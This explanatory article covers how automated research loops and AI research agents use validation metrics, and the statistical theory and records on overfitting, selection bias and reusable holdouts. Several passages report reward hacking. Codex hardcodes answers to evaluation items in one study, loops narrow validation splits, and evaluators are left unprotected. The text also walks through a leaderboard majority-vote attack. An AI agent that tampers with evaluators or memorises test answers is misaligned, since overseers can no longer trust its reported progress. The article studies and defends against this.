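# When automated research systems choose the metrics that define their own progress

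## How an automated research loop uses a metric, and who chooses it

Automated research systems are programs that run experiments, mostly on machine-learning models, and use the results to decide what to try next. They work in a research loop, repeatedly proposing a change, running it, scoring the result, and keeping or discarding the change. Older systems adjust settings or assemble neural networks from a predefined set of parts. Newer ones are research agents, in which a language model writes the code, runs the experiments, and decides which to run next.

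An automated research loop uses a metric to decide whether to keep each change. If the metric improves for some reason other than progress, the loop still keeps the change and builds the next one on it. People used to choose the metric and maintain the code that computed it. Research agents now often compute it themselves, and some choose it or build the test behind it. Whether a reported gain reflects progress then depends partly on what the system did to the metric.

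### One loop, step by step

A small and much-copied loop comes from Andrej Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*. Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, lets an agent improve the training of a small language model overnight. Three files matter:

- `prepare.py` prepares the data and contains the scoring function. The agent must leave it alone.
- `train.py` contains the model and the training procedure. The agent may change anything in it.
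- `program.md` contains the agent's instructions in plain English. The human writes it.

In each turn the agent edits `train.py` and starts a training run that stops after five minutes. The scoring function then tests the new model on a validation set, which is text the model did not train on. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it goes back to the earlier version. The agent runs about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night.

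The score is validation bits per byte, or val_bpb. A language model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026), which adapts Karpathy's script, gives the calculation:

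val_bpb = (total loss over the validation text) ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes in that text)

A lower score is better. Dividing by ln 2 converts the loss into bits, and dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps the score comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

The five-minute limit is effectively part of the metric too. An edit can lower val_bpb by making the model learn more from each training step or by fitting more steps into the time limit. In *AutoScientists* (2026), teams of agents worked on a version of this task and accepted seven improvements. Some raised the number of steps, while others enlarged the model or improved the quality of each step. Karpathy accepts that the loop therefore finds the best model for one machine and one time budget, and that scores from different machines can't be compared.

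*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's own agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, and that the same 20 changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%.

### Four jobs for a metric

A metric can guide the search, select the final result, support a published claim, and stand for the real aim. Autoresearch uses val_bpb as both the search score and the selection score. Each new edit starts from the script with the lowest val_bpb so far, and the human gets the lowest-scoring script in the morning. A more cautious design could search with five-minute runs and choose among a few finalists with longer ones.

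Karpathy based his public claim on a different metric, "time to GPT-2", which is defined in the *Leaderboard* of nanochat, the larger training project that autoresearch simplifies. It measures how long eight high-end graphics processors take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. The agent had searched on a small model of depth 12, but its changes also worked at depth 24, where they cut the time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. This matches the 11% that Kahn reports. The result is much better evidence than a lower val_bpb on the small model would have been, because the agent had been optimising for a different test on a smaller model.

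CORE scores, however, vary between identical runs. Before the agent's changes went in, Karpathy ran the same training command seven times. The scores ranged from 0.25119 to 0.26765, and the threshold for beating GPT-2 is 0.256525, so three runs failed and four passed. Leaderboard entrants are therefore asked to report val_bpb as well. The agent's record is based on five runs that averaged 0.2690, comfortably above the threshold.

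The maintainers want changes that work across a range of model sizes and do not bloat the code, which neither number fully measures. A person judges whether an entry meets both criteria before accepting it.

Using one dataset for several of these purposes causes problems. *MAGNET* (2026) describes a loop that uses a single evaluation set to find errors, pick models and decide when to stop, and it warns that the chosen model may fit that set in particular. Choosing the next candidate based on scores already obtained on the same data is called adaptive reuse. *MAGNET* recommends using a separate test set for the final report. This set is a hidden test if neither the agent nor the search can see its labels or scores. Separate data can also be used to measure inflation in the selection score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies loops that rewrite a model's instructions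 for classifying text, and calculates inflation as accuracy on the items used for selection minus final accuracy on 600 held-out items.

### What the systems search over

AutoML (automated machine learning) automates any of the steps between raw data and a finished model. Much of it is hyperparameter optimisation, a search over settings, such as the learning rate, that training itself does not adjust. The search can try settings at random, modify or combine the best so far, or use a statistical model of earlier results to choose what to try next. The user supplies the objective, as *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy* (2026) notes, and each setting is usually scored by the model's performance on a validation set.

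Neural architecture search, or NAS, looks for the layout of a neural network: which operations it contains and how they connect. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, trace it to the late 1980s at least. Common search spaces run from a few thousand layouts to more than 10²⁰. Writing *a* for an architecture and *w* for the weights that training sets, the usual problem is

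minimise L_val(w\*(a), a) over *a*, where w\*(a) is the *w* that minimises L_train(w, a).

The search uses training data to set each network's weights and validation data to choose between networks. The validation set therefore acts as training data for the choice of architecture, so a good score on it is weaker evidence than it seems. Fully training every candidate would take too much computation, so many methods estimate performance with a shortcut, such as extrapolating from the early part of training.

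Research agents can read and write files and run commands, so they search over whatever code the model can write instead of choosing from such a menu. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) describes a system in which agents draft tasks, generate ideas, run experiments, construct baselines, analyse the results and write the report. The score may be a validation number, as in autoresearch, or a check against a written rubric at each stage, as in Ha's system. When critics told Karpathy that autoresearch had rediscovered part of AutoML, he replied that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison". Both sides have a point, because the loop is the same but a program that can write arbitrary code can also write or rewrite the code that produces its score.

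### How much control the system has over its score

Arrangements differ in how much of the measurement they hand over. From least to most:

1. *A fixed external score.* Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *1GC-7RC*, set coding agents seven machine-learning tasks and compute the official scores with an original script and dataset that sit outside the agent's workspace. Fixed does not mean hidden: the agents work beside copies of both, and four of the seven tasks score on validation data.
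2. *A score that the agent computes on its own data splits.* In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), an agent had to write a classifier and print a validation score, and it planned to set aside 10% of the training data for that purpose. A bug in its draft put the same half of the data into both training and validation. The agent noticed and repaired this before its first successful run. Had it not, the printed score would have rewarded memory.
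3. *Datasets and metrics that the agent picks from a list.* An agent that must show a method works on text classification might have ten public datasets and four accuracy measures to choose from. Each of the forty results could be correct, and the choice among them could still mislead.
4. *An evaluator that the agent designs.* Simon Willison describes an experiment in shrinking a large model by storing most of its weights at 2-bit precision. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of the paper and reported that quality was "indistinguishable" from the 4-bit version on its own evaluations. Willison found the description of those evaluations thin and could not tell how much quality had suffered.

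Autoresearch belongs near the top of this list, although its restrictions on the agent may not be enforced. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) carefully lists what its agents may not touch in the same task, including the time budget, the amount of text evaluated, the scoring function and the data files. But a prohibition in a text file is only an instruction. AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation* notes that Karpathy's protocol tells the agent to leave the evaluator alone, which does not show that any access control stops the agent from changing it. Independent measurement also requires that the scoring data, code and operator all be outside the loop's control.

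### Four ways a score misleads

Validation overfitting is a gain that comes from the particular examples in the validation set and disappears on new data. In the crudest case, an agent copies the answers to those examples into its program.

Luck in training also produces false gains. The same script gives a different score when it starts from a different random seed, so a loop that keeps every improvement also keeps its lucky runs. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) measured this on a version of autoresearch for a Mac mini and found that repeated runs of one recipe had a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte. Halving the depth setting brought a gain about nine times that size, and halving the batch size brought one about three times that size. A single run would probably reveal either of these, but not the many small gains that a long search accumulates. The paper also cites an estimate,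 based on 693 runs of unchanged code on a similar benchmark, that a check with a single seed would count about one in seven useless changes as improvements. *Regimes* (2026) illustrates the risk with a run of its improvement loop that accepted five changes in a row, although the gain peaked at 0.09 after the third and had fallen to 0.01 by the end.

A proxy metric is an easier measure that stands in for the thing one cares about. A poor proxy leads to the wrong change even when it is computed exactly. For example, Karpathy had tuned nanochat's batch size, the amount of text per training step, on a depth-12 model and found that half a million tokens worked best. At depth 26, the size used on the leaderboard, a million worked better.

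Metric drift is a change over time in what a score means, caused by changes in the data, the grader or the systems under test. In March 2026 nanochat moved to a new training dataset, and its val_bpb dropped from about 0.746 to 0.719. The validation text also changed, and nanochat warns readers not to compare the two figures.

Evaluator tampering means raising the score by changing the code or data that produce it. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) mentions loops that narrow the validation split, which makes the test easier while its name stays the same. Rules against tampering need exact wording. The modded-nanogpt speedrun, for example, is a public contest to train a small language model quickly. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) tells its reviewer for this task that the printed loss must remain the average over exactly 10,485,760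 validation tokens, in their natural order.

Tampering is one form of metric gaming, also called reward hacking, which is any way of raising a score without improving what it should measure. An agent can also game a metric without touching the evaluator. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) tested a loop on a real product task, finding which verses of the Quran a noisy speech transcript contains. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each got the same blank file and a read-only scoring script, and each did three runs. Codex reached an average error score of 0.0071, against 0.0783 for Claude Code. Much of that lead came from writing answers to individual evaluation items into the program, which is both metric gaming and validation overfitting. Codex wrote in between 19 and 41 verse numbers per run, while Claude Code wrote in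 none.

### Goodhart's law and its limits

The usual explanation for such results is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide to what it was meant to capture once people or programs start optimising it. Askarbekuly and colleagues apply the law to loops like theirs. It is a sound warning, but it doesn't explain how much less reliable the measure becomes, how soon, or through what process.

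The gap between a metric and the real goal can be small. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied overtuning, where a search ends with a configuration that generalises worse than an earlier best candidate. They found it was more common than people had assumed, but typically mild and only occasionally severe. Karpathy's agent optimised val_bpb over 700 experiments, and the gains still carried over to a larger model. Codex could also do well without memorising. When Askarbekuly and colleagues repeated their study with a held-out test set and other safeguards, the memorising stopped, and Codex's programs had a lower average error than Claude Code's on the main parts of the held-out task (0.085 against 0.121).

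A score can mislead even without pressure to optimize it. For example, nobody was gaming val_bpb when nanochat changed its dataset. Different causes of misleading scores need different fixes. Fresh data expose overfitting but don't improve a poor proxy, and locking the evaluator stops tampering but doesn't prevent lucky results.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical results bound how far a reused score can be from the true value under stated assumptions. These bounds mostly concern worst cases, and the error in a real search may be much smaller. Re-analyses of stored searches show how often a problem occurred and how large it was, if someone also recorded scores on untouched data. They are weaker evidence about research agents, because an ordinary tuning program, unlike some agents, cannot edit its own evaluator. Replications test whether a published gain holds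 up in a fair comparison, but a failed replication alone does not identify what went wrong.

Controlled experiments can identify causes if only one thing changes at a time. Askarbekuly and colleagues changed four things between their two studies, and they are careful not to credit any single change with ending the memorising. Case reports from working teams describe real settings rather than controlled ones. However, people write up what struck them, so these reports can show that a failure happens but not how often.

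METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, addresses the larger question of whether agents speed up AI research at all. It draws on anecdotes, benchmark scores and measurements of uplift, meaning how much faster work goes with AI than without. It also uses public challenges such as the NanoGPT speedrun, where agents' contributions can be compared with years of human records. Such records are hard to fake, but each covers one narrow task.

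## What theory says about selecting on a repeatedly used score

Suppose a research loop has trained 100 models to sort examples into categories, and each model would get exactly 80% of new examples right. The loop scores them all on the same 1,000 validation examples and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores will differ, because each model does a little better or worse on those particular examples than it would in general. The standard error, which is the typical size of this luck, is

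√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points.

If the models make their mistakes independently, the best of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the models' true score. The winner should therefore score about 83.2%, although it is no better than the other 99. The extra 3 points are selection bias and would disappear on new data.

The table gives the expected bias in percentage points for other cases, still with a true accuracy of 80% and using the normal approximation.

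| Candidates | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 increases the bias by only about 50%, while using ten times as much data reduces it by more than two thirds.

Selection can also pick the wrong model. If one of the 100 were truly 82% accurate and the rest 80%, the better one would score highest only about one time in five, because at least one of the other 99 would usually score higher by chance. If the better model were 90% accurate, it would almost always score highest.

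*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the standard guarantee for k models chosen before anyone sees a score. The probability that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n), where n is the number of examples. For 100 models and 1,000 examples, all the scores are within 6.4 points of the truth with 95% confidence. This margin is about twice the expected bias, because the guarantee must hold for all the models at once, whatever their accuracy.

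### Why adaptive reuse is worse

These figures rely on the usual error estimate, which requires the model to be independent of the validation data. Adaptive reuse breaks this assumption because, as Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout*, changing a model in response to a validation score makes the model depend on the validation data.

Blum and Hardt show how much damage this can do with an attack on a competition leaderboard. The attacker has to guess hidden yes/no labels and sees a score after each submission:

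1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that scored 50% or better.
3. For each example, find the answer that most of the kept lists gave.
4. Submit those majority answers.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 random lists, the best single list would score about 52.6% and the majority vote about 61%, though neither would do better than chance on other data. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to inflate the score this much.

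The error grows roughly as √(ln k / n) with a fixed list, but much faster, as √(k/n), under this attack. Kaggle, the competition platform that Blum and Hardt use as their example, rounded its scores to five decimal places, which was too fine to prevent the attack. The rounding would have to be about a thousand times coarser to start hiding the signal in 4,000 labels.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, point out that the attack resembles the common practice of combining selected models into an ensemble. No sensible research agent would submit random answers, but a loop carries out a mild version of the attack if it averages the models that did best on the validation set and then scores the average on that same set.

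Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) produced the same effect with an ordinary-looking analysis in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (data kept out of training), each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, selected the 500 with the strongest correlations in training, and combined them by majority vote to predict the label. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, but its true accuracy was 50% because the attributes were unrelated to the label.

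### The reusable holdout

The remedy that Dwork and colleagues propose is to put a program between the analyst and the holdout data. The program, Thresholdout, starts with a threshold and a budget. For each model the analyst wants to check, it does the following:

1. It computes the model's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than the threshold, with some random noise added, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
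3. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with noise added, and takes one unit from the budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Replacing any one holdout example hardly changes the probabilities of the answers. This property is differential privacy, which computer scientists first developed to protect people's records. Here it keeps the analyst from learning much about individual examples, and so from fitting them. The number of questions can grow exponentially with n, the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that use up budget grows more slowly than n².

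Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the experiment with random labels. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier. However, they used a lower threshold and less noise than their proof requires, so the experiment supports the method, but the formal guarantee does not cover it.

Thresholdout does not suit modern neural networks very well. If a network gets nearly all of its training examples right, its training score will differ from its holdout score almost every time, and each check where they differ will use up some of the budget. The theorem allows the first estimate to come from another source, such as a second held-out dataset, but somebody has to supply that data.

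### The Ladder

There is also a general obstacle to answering every question accurately. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do so for more than roughly n² adaptively chosen questions in the worst case. Blum and Hardt get around this by asking for less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, only has to keep the best score so far accurate, which is all a leaderboard needs. It works with a loss (lower is better) between 0 and 1 and a step size η:

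1. Set the best loss to infinity.
2. Take the next model and compute its loss on the holdout data.
3. If that loss is lower than the best loss by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, make it the new best loss, and publish it.
4. Otherwise publish the old best loss again.
5. Return to step 2.

A participant who submits a slightly better or slightly worse model does not learn which it was. This matters a great deal against the majority-vote attack, which depends on telling a score of 50.5% from one of 49.5%.

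The proof counts the possible histories of answers a participant could see. The loss can improve by η only about 1/η times before it reaches zero, so each history is determined by when those improvements happened and what the new values were. A smaller η makes the published score more precise but allows more improvements, which reveal more about the data. The best tradeoff is to set η near n^(−1/3), and the worst-case error then shrinks at about that rate, ignoring logarithmic factors. Even for a fixed list, no method can achieve an error rate better than √(ln k / n).

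For 4,000 examples, n^(−1/3) is about 6 points, far more than most real improvements. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a version that calculates the step from the data. It accepts a new model if the gain exceeds s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the per-example differences in loss between the new model and the previous best. If two equally accurate classifiers disagree on 15% of 4,000 examples, the step is about 0.6 points.

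This version has no proof behind it, and Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic. Its rule amounts to a significance test at roughly the 0.15 level, repeated many times without correction. It did withstand their attack. They also replayed 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition through it and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle. Since that competition had little overfitting, the replay mainly shows that the Ladder did no harm.

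*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later improved the Ladder's error rate from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4) by adding randomness. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the Ladder is weaker when a participant has several accounts, because the data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to the number of accounts. Several research agents that pool their results but each get feedback from a separate Ladder would be in much the same position.

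Many research loops already keep a change only if it beats the best score so far. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who use the holdout set only to check for a clear improvement are in effect running the Ladder, which may be why reusing the set often does little harm. This comparison doesn't apply to an agent that reads the exact score of every rejected change, because the Ladder doesn't reveal those scores.

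### Counting the possible messages

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, apply the same counting idea to research agents. They use a theorem that goes back to Dwork and colleagues. Suppose the final model depends on the validation data only through one of M possible messages, and the set of possible messages was settled before anyone saw the data. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

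|validation loss − true loss| ≤ √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

The true loss is the average loss on new data from the same source as the validation set. Before seeing the validation data, one could list the model that each of the M possible messages would lead to. None of these M models depends on the validation data, so the guarantee for a fixed list applies to all of them. The loop's actual result must be one of the M, however adaptive the search was, because the message only determines which one.

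The theorem's bound depends on how much information a loop received from the validation set rather than how many models it tried. An accuracy score on 5,000 examples can take 5,001 values, so 50 exact scores allow up to 5,001⁵⁰ messages, and with δ = 0.05 the bound is about 21 points. Fifty yes/no answers allow 2⁵⁰ messages, which lowers the bound to 6.2 points.

### The one-bit ladder

Bertran and colleagues reduce the feedback further with a variant of the Ladder. It never shows the agent a score. The steps are:

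1. Before the search, fix the maximum number of queries and the maximum number of improvements. Bertran and colleagues use 50 and 7.
2. The agent submits a model, and the program computes its loss on the validation set.
3. If the loss is lower than the best so far, by any margin, the program stores the model as the new best and answers "improved".
4. Otherwise it answers "not improved".
5. The search ends after 50 queries or 7 improvements, whichever comes first.

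The original Ladder limits the number of improvements by requiring a minimum gain, whereas this version caps the number directly. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier score to beat. At the j-th improvement, the agent's history therefore depends only on which of the other 49 queries produced the remaining j − 1 improvements, which gives C(49, j − 1) possibilities, where C is the binomial coefficient.

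Bertran and colleagues want all seven bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, so they divide the 5% chance of failure equally and give each improvement δ = 0.05/7. With n = 5,000, the first bound is √(ln(280)/10,000), or about 2.4 points. The others follow in the same way:

| Improvement | Possible histories | Bound (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 |
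| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1,906,884 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

The number of histories grows by a factor of 14 million, while the bound only doubles. A team can also use the bounds to show that a search made real progress. If the first model scores 80% and the seventh scores 90%, the first model's true accuracy is at most 82.4% and the seventh's is at least 85.3%. A gain of 5 points would not be enough to show progress, because the two margins add up to 7.1 points.

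These margins are wider than necessary for accurate classifiers, whose scores vary less. For a model at about 94% accuracy on 5,000 images, Bertran and colleagues replace the general bound with one specific to right-or-wrong scores, which shrinks the seventh margin from 4.7 points either way to 2.5 below and 2.0 above.

Longer searches need more data to keep the same bound. If the limits were 700 queries and 20 improvements, which are the totals from Karpathy's agent, a one-bit ladder on a classification task with 5,000 examples would have a final bound of about 9.6 points. Getting back to 4.7 would take nearly 21,000 examples. The limits must also be set in advance. A team gets no guarantee if it lets its agent run until the results look good and then puts the observed number of improvements into the formula.

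In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, one-bit answers guided the search about as well as full scores did.

### Why overfitting may stay small anyway

Most loops use neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder, yet the worst case seems rare. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, for instance, reports little evidence of substantial overfitting across more than a hundred Kaggle competitions.

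One is that the models are alike. Mania and colleagues compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They counted two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. The average pair agreed on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Models that fail on the same examples also get lucky together, so testing a hundred of them gives fewer separate chances of a fluke. If every pair among the 100 models in the opening example agreed on 85% of the examples, the winner's expected bias would fall from 3.2 points to about 2.2.

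Automated searches produce similar models too. Mania and colleagues ran DARTS, a neural architecture search method, and found that 20 randomly chosen configurations agreed on 97.5% of images on average. Independent models with the same average accuracy, 96.8%, would already agree on about 94%, so the excess agreement is only about 3.5 percentage points.

The formal gain from similarity is modest. For models as accurate as the ImageNet ones, the ordinary guarantee keeps every score within one percentage point of its true value for up to 257,397 fixed models tested on 50,000 images. Accounting for similarity allows about four times as many models. An additional assumption about which images are easy raises the number to 100 million, but real models do not quite satisfy it. These counts apply to lists of models fixed in advance. The adaptive version of the result requires similarity among all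 the models a search might have proposed, which is much harder to check than similarity among those it did propose. Similarity is plausible as an explanation, but it offers little protection when an agent can write any program.

Another explanation is that successful methods have short descriptions. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) measure how many bits it takes to describe a method well enough for an imaginary referee to reproduce the result. The referee knows everything that was known when the test set was created and nothing discovered since. For ImageNet, the description can include "train with momentum 0.9" without further explanation, because the technique is older than the test set. It has to spell out how batch normalization works, because that technique came later and may have become popular by doing well on such tests.

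The millions of trained weights need no description, since the referee trains a new network from a different random start. Arora and Zhang estimate that ResNet-152, an image classifier, can be described in 426 to 1,032 bits, depending on how they encode English and whether the referee already knows an earlier network called AlexNet. ResNet-152 had a measured error of 4.49%, where an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's top five guesses. The description lengths imply that its true error is at most 7.39% to 9.49%, depending on which length is used. These bounds rule out extreme overfitting but still allow a true error about twice the measured one.

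Bertran and colleagues test the idea with three agents. One searches for a method, another compresses that method into a short prompt, and the third tries to reproduce the result from the prompt and the training data. The prompt is the message in the theorem, but the bound it gives is weak. With 5,000 examples, a prompt of up to 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 gives a margin of about 20 points, because the formula allows for every possible string of tokens, including nonsense. The bound also applies only to the third agent's model, not to the original. The third agent's success or failure is better evidence, because a gain that came from memorising validation examples should not survive the compression.

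Another explanation is that researchers mostly forget older results, so information about a test set does not build up. Arora and Zhang object that this seems impossible to test and does not show how to avoid overfitting. Mania and colleagues think several explanations probably apply at once. These explanations all describe how people and programs usually behave, and an automated research loop under strong pressure to raise its score may behave differently.

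### Where the bounds stop

The bounds compare validation loss with true loss under the same definition of loss, so the two can agree even when that loss is a poor proxy. For autoresearch, a tight bound would mean that an improvement in val_bpb should also appear on fresh text from the same source, but not that the same change would help a larger model.

Letting an agent choose the metric weakens the statistical guarantee surprisingly little if the options are listed beforehand. With 40 measures to choose from, all computed on the same validation examples, M becomes 40 times larger, but the last bound in the one-bit example rises only from 4.7 to 5.1 points. Even if every score is accurate, the agent's choice among them can still mislead. If the agent invents a measure after seeing the data, the theorem does not apply because there is no list to count.

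The bounds also apply to a particular trained model, so they do not show whether its training recipe won because of a lucky random seed. They do not cover evaluator tampering either, because the theorem is about the loss that the original scoring code would compute on the original data.

The counting argument also requires that the agent learn about the validation data only through the messages. If an agent can open a file with 5,000 yes/no labels, it can receive any of 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ different messages, and the bound rises to a useless 59 points. In the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, the software enforces this requirement by keeping the validation examples out of the agent's workspace.

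It can't remove what a language model has already learned. A model pretrained on the test data may have memorized some of the answers. A model may also have learned which methods did well on a famous benchmark, which is knowledge that Arora and Zhang don't allow their referee to have. A five-word prompt can then produce an excellent result because the agent already had the rest of the information.

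Bertran and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give two reasons to think it did not drive their results. Their agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and reproduction got worse when the prompts became very short. Both observations are evidence against complete recall, but an agent with partial memory could behave the same way. A more direct test, which they leave for future work, would use data collected after the language model's training ended.

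## Records of hyperparameter searches and reused benchmarks

The worst-case bounds allow far more overfitting than most searches seem to produce. Stored records can show how much occurred if someone also scored the candidates on data the search never used. Several research groups have published full logs of their hyperparameter searches, with a validation score and a test score for every configuration. Researchers have also collected new test data for a few benchmarks that whole communities had reused for years.

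### Measuring overtuning

Schneider and colleagues follow the incumbent, which is the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. Each new incumbent has a lower validation error than the one before it, but its error on untouched test data may be higher. They define overtuning at any point in a search as

overtuning = (test error of the current incumbent) − (lowest test error of any incumbent so far).

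Suppose a search produces three incumbents:

| Incumbent | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The search ends with incumbent 3, although incumbent 2 was better on new data, so overtuning is 0.17 − 0.15 = 0.02. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement that any incumbent made over the first one, which is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05. The result is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, so the search lost 40% of the gain it had found. A value above 1 means the final configuration is worse than the first. If incumbent 3 had a test error of 0.22, relative overtuning would be 1.4.

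Overtuning differs from meta-overfitting, which is Schneider and colleagues' term for the gap between validation and test error. In the example, the final gap is 0.05. If every incumbent had the same gap, the validation scores would all be too optimistic but would still rank the incumbents correctly, and overtuning would be zero. Overtuning is therefore the relevant measure for choosing the best model, though the gap still matters to anyone publishing the score.

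A third measure, test regret, compares the final choice with every configuration the search tried, including those that were never the incumbent. If the search above had also tried a configuration with a validation error of 0.13 and a test error of 0.14 after incumbent 3, overtuning would still be 0.02 but test regret would be 0.03.

### Seven collections of searches

The logs come from seven published collections. In all of them, the configurations tried were chosen at random or taken from a fixed grid. Most concern tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns like a spreadsheet.

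| Collection | Models and data | Configurations per search | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet | Small neural networks, 4 regression datasets | 62,208 | Almost none |
| LCBench | Neural networks, 35 classification datasets | 2,000 | Minimal |
| PD1 | Larger neural networks, 18 tasks | 1,300 or more | Minimal |
| WDTB | 8 learning algorithms, 45 datasets | About 400 | Worst for classification scored by accuracy |
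| TabZilla | About 20 algorithms, 176 datasets | About 29 | Worst for neural networks and two-class problems |
| TabRepo | Tree-based, linear and neural models, 175 datasets | 30 or more | In over half of searches |
| Reshuffling | 4 algorithms, 10 datasets | 500 | In over half of searches |

Across all seven collections, about 60% of the searches that Schneider and colleagues analysed showed no overtuning. About 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible gain, and about 10% ended with a configuration worse than the first one tried. In TabRepo and the reshuffling collection, that last share was more than 15%.

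These percentages leave out about 38.5% of the searches, in which no incumbent improved on the first configuration's test score by even 0.001 (0.1 percentage points when the score is accuracy). Relative overtuning divides by that improvement, so it becomes very large when the improvement is tiny and is undefined when it is zero. The exclusion is reasonable, but it removes searches whose first configuration was the best, even if they went on to replace it with something worse. The 10% of analysed searches that ended worse than they began make up only about 6% of all searches. If every excluded search had also ended worse than it began, the figure would be about 45%. The true share is somewhere in between, and many of the excluded losses may be trivial.

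The pooled figures also depend on which collections contributed the most searches. Going by their designs, FCNet has 16 searches, PD1 has 36 and LCBench has 70, while the reshuffling collection has 14,400. The finding that "about 60% show none" therefore mostly describes tabular problems, and it could easily be too pessimistic for large neural networks.

### Data, metrics and models

The reshuffling collection is the most useful for finding causes because its creators varied each factor separately. They crossed four learning algorithms with three metrics, three dataset sizes and four validation methods, and repeated every combination ten times on each of ten datasets. Schneider and colleagues fitted one statistical model to the odds that a search shows any overtuning, and another to the size of relative overtuning when it occurs. The table converts some of their coefficients into multipliers.

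| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Size when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| 5-fold cross-validation instead of one split | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| The same, repeated five times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |
| CatBoost instead of elastic net | × 5.0 | × 15 |

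In 5-fold cross-validation, the program divides the data into five parts, trains five times with a different part left out each time, and averages the scores on the left-out parts. Every example is used once for validation, whereas a single 80/20 split of 500 examples uses only 100. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 100 examples is 4 percentage points, which is larger than the difference in accuracy between many reasonable configurations.

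The metrics differ in how much of a model's output they use. Accuracy counts right answers, while log loss also depends on how much probability the model gave to the right answer. ROC AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Accuracy on 100 examples changes in steps of one percentage point, so a search finds a new best configuration less often. This may be why overtuning is less frequent with accuracy but larger when it happens. Log loss seems the safest of the three overall.

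The choice of model had the largest effect on overtuning. Elastic net is a simple linear method, while CatBoost combines many decision trees and has more ways to fit the quirks of a validation set. Repeated cross-validation removed most of CatBoost's overtuning.

The statistical models leave out interactions between factors, so each multiplier is an average over quite different situations. Schneider and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

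### Does a longer search make matters worse?

In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) made an early argument that choosing a model by its validation score can overfit the validation data. A validation score has bias, an error in the same direction every time, and variance, an error that changes with the particular sample of data. A constant bias wouldn't affect which configuration wins, but variance lets a configuration win by suiting that sample. Cawley and Talbot therefore argue that low variance is at least as important as low bias. Schneider and colleagues report that in Cawley and Talbot's experiments with synthetic data, validation performance kept improving while test performance got worse. Cawley and Talbot's evidence from real data was more limited.

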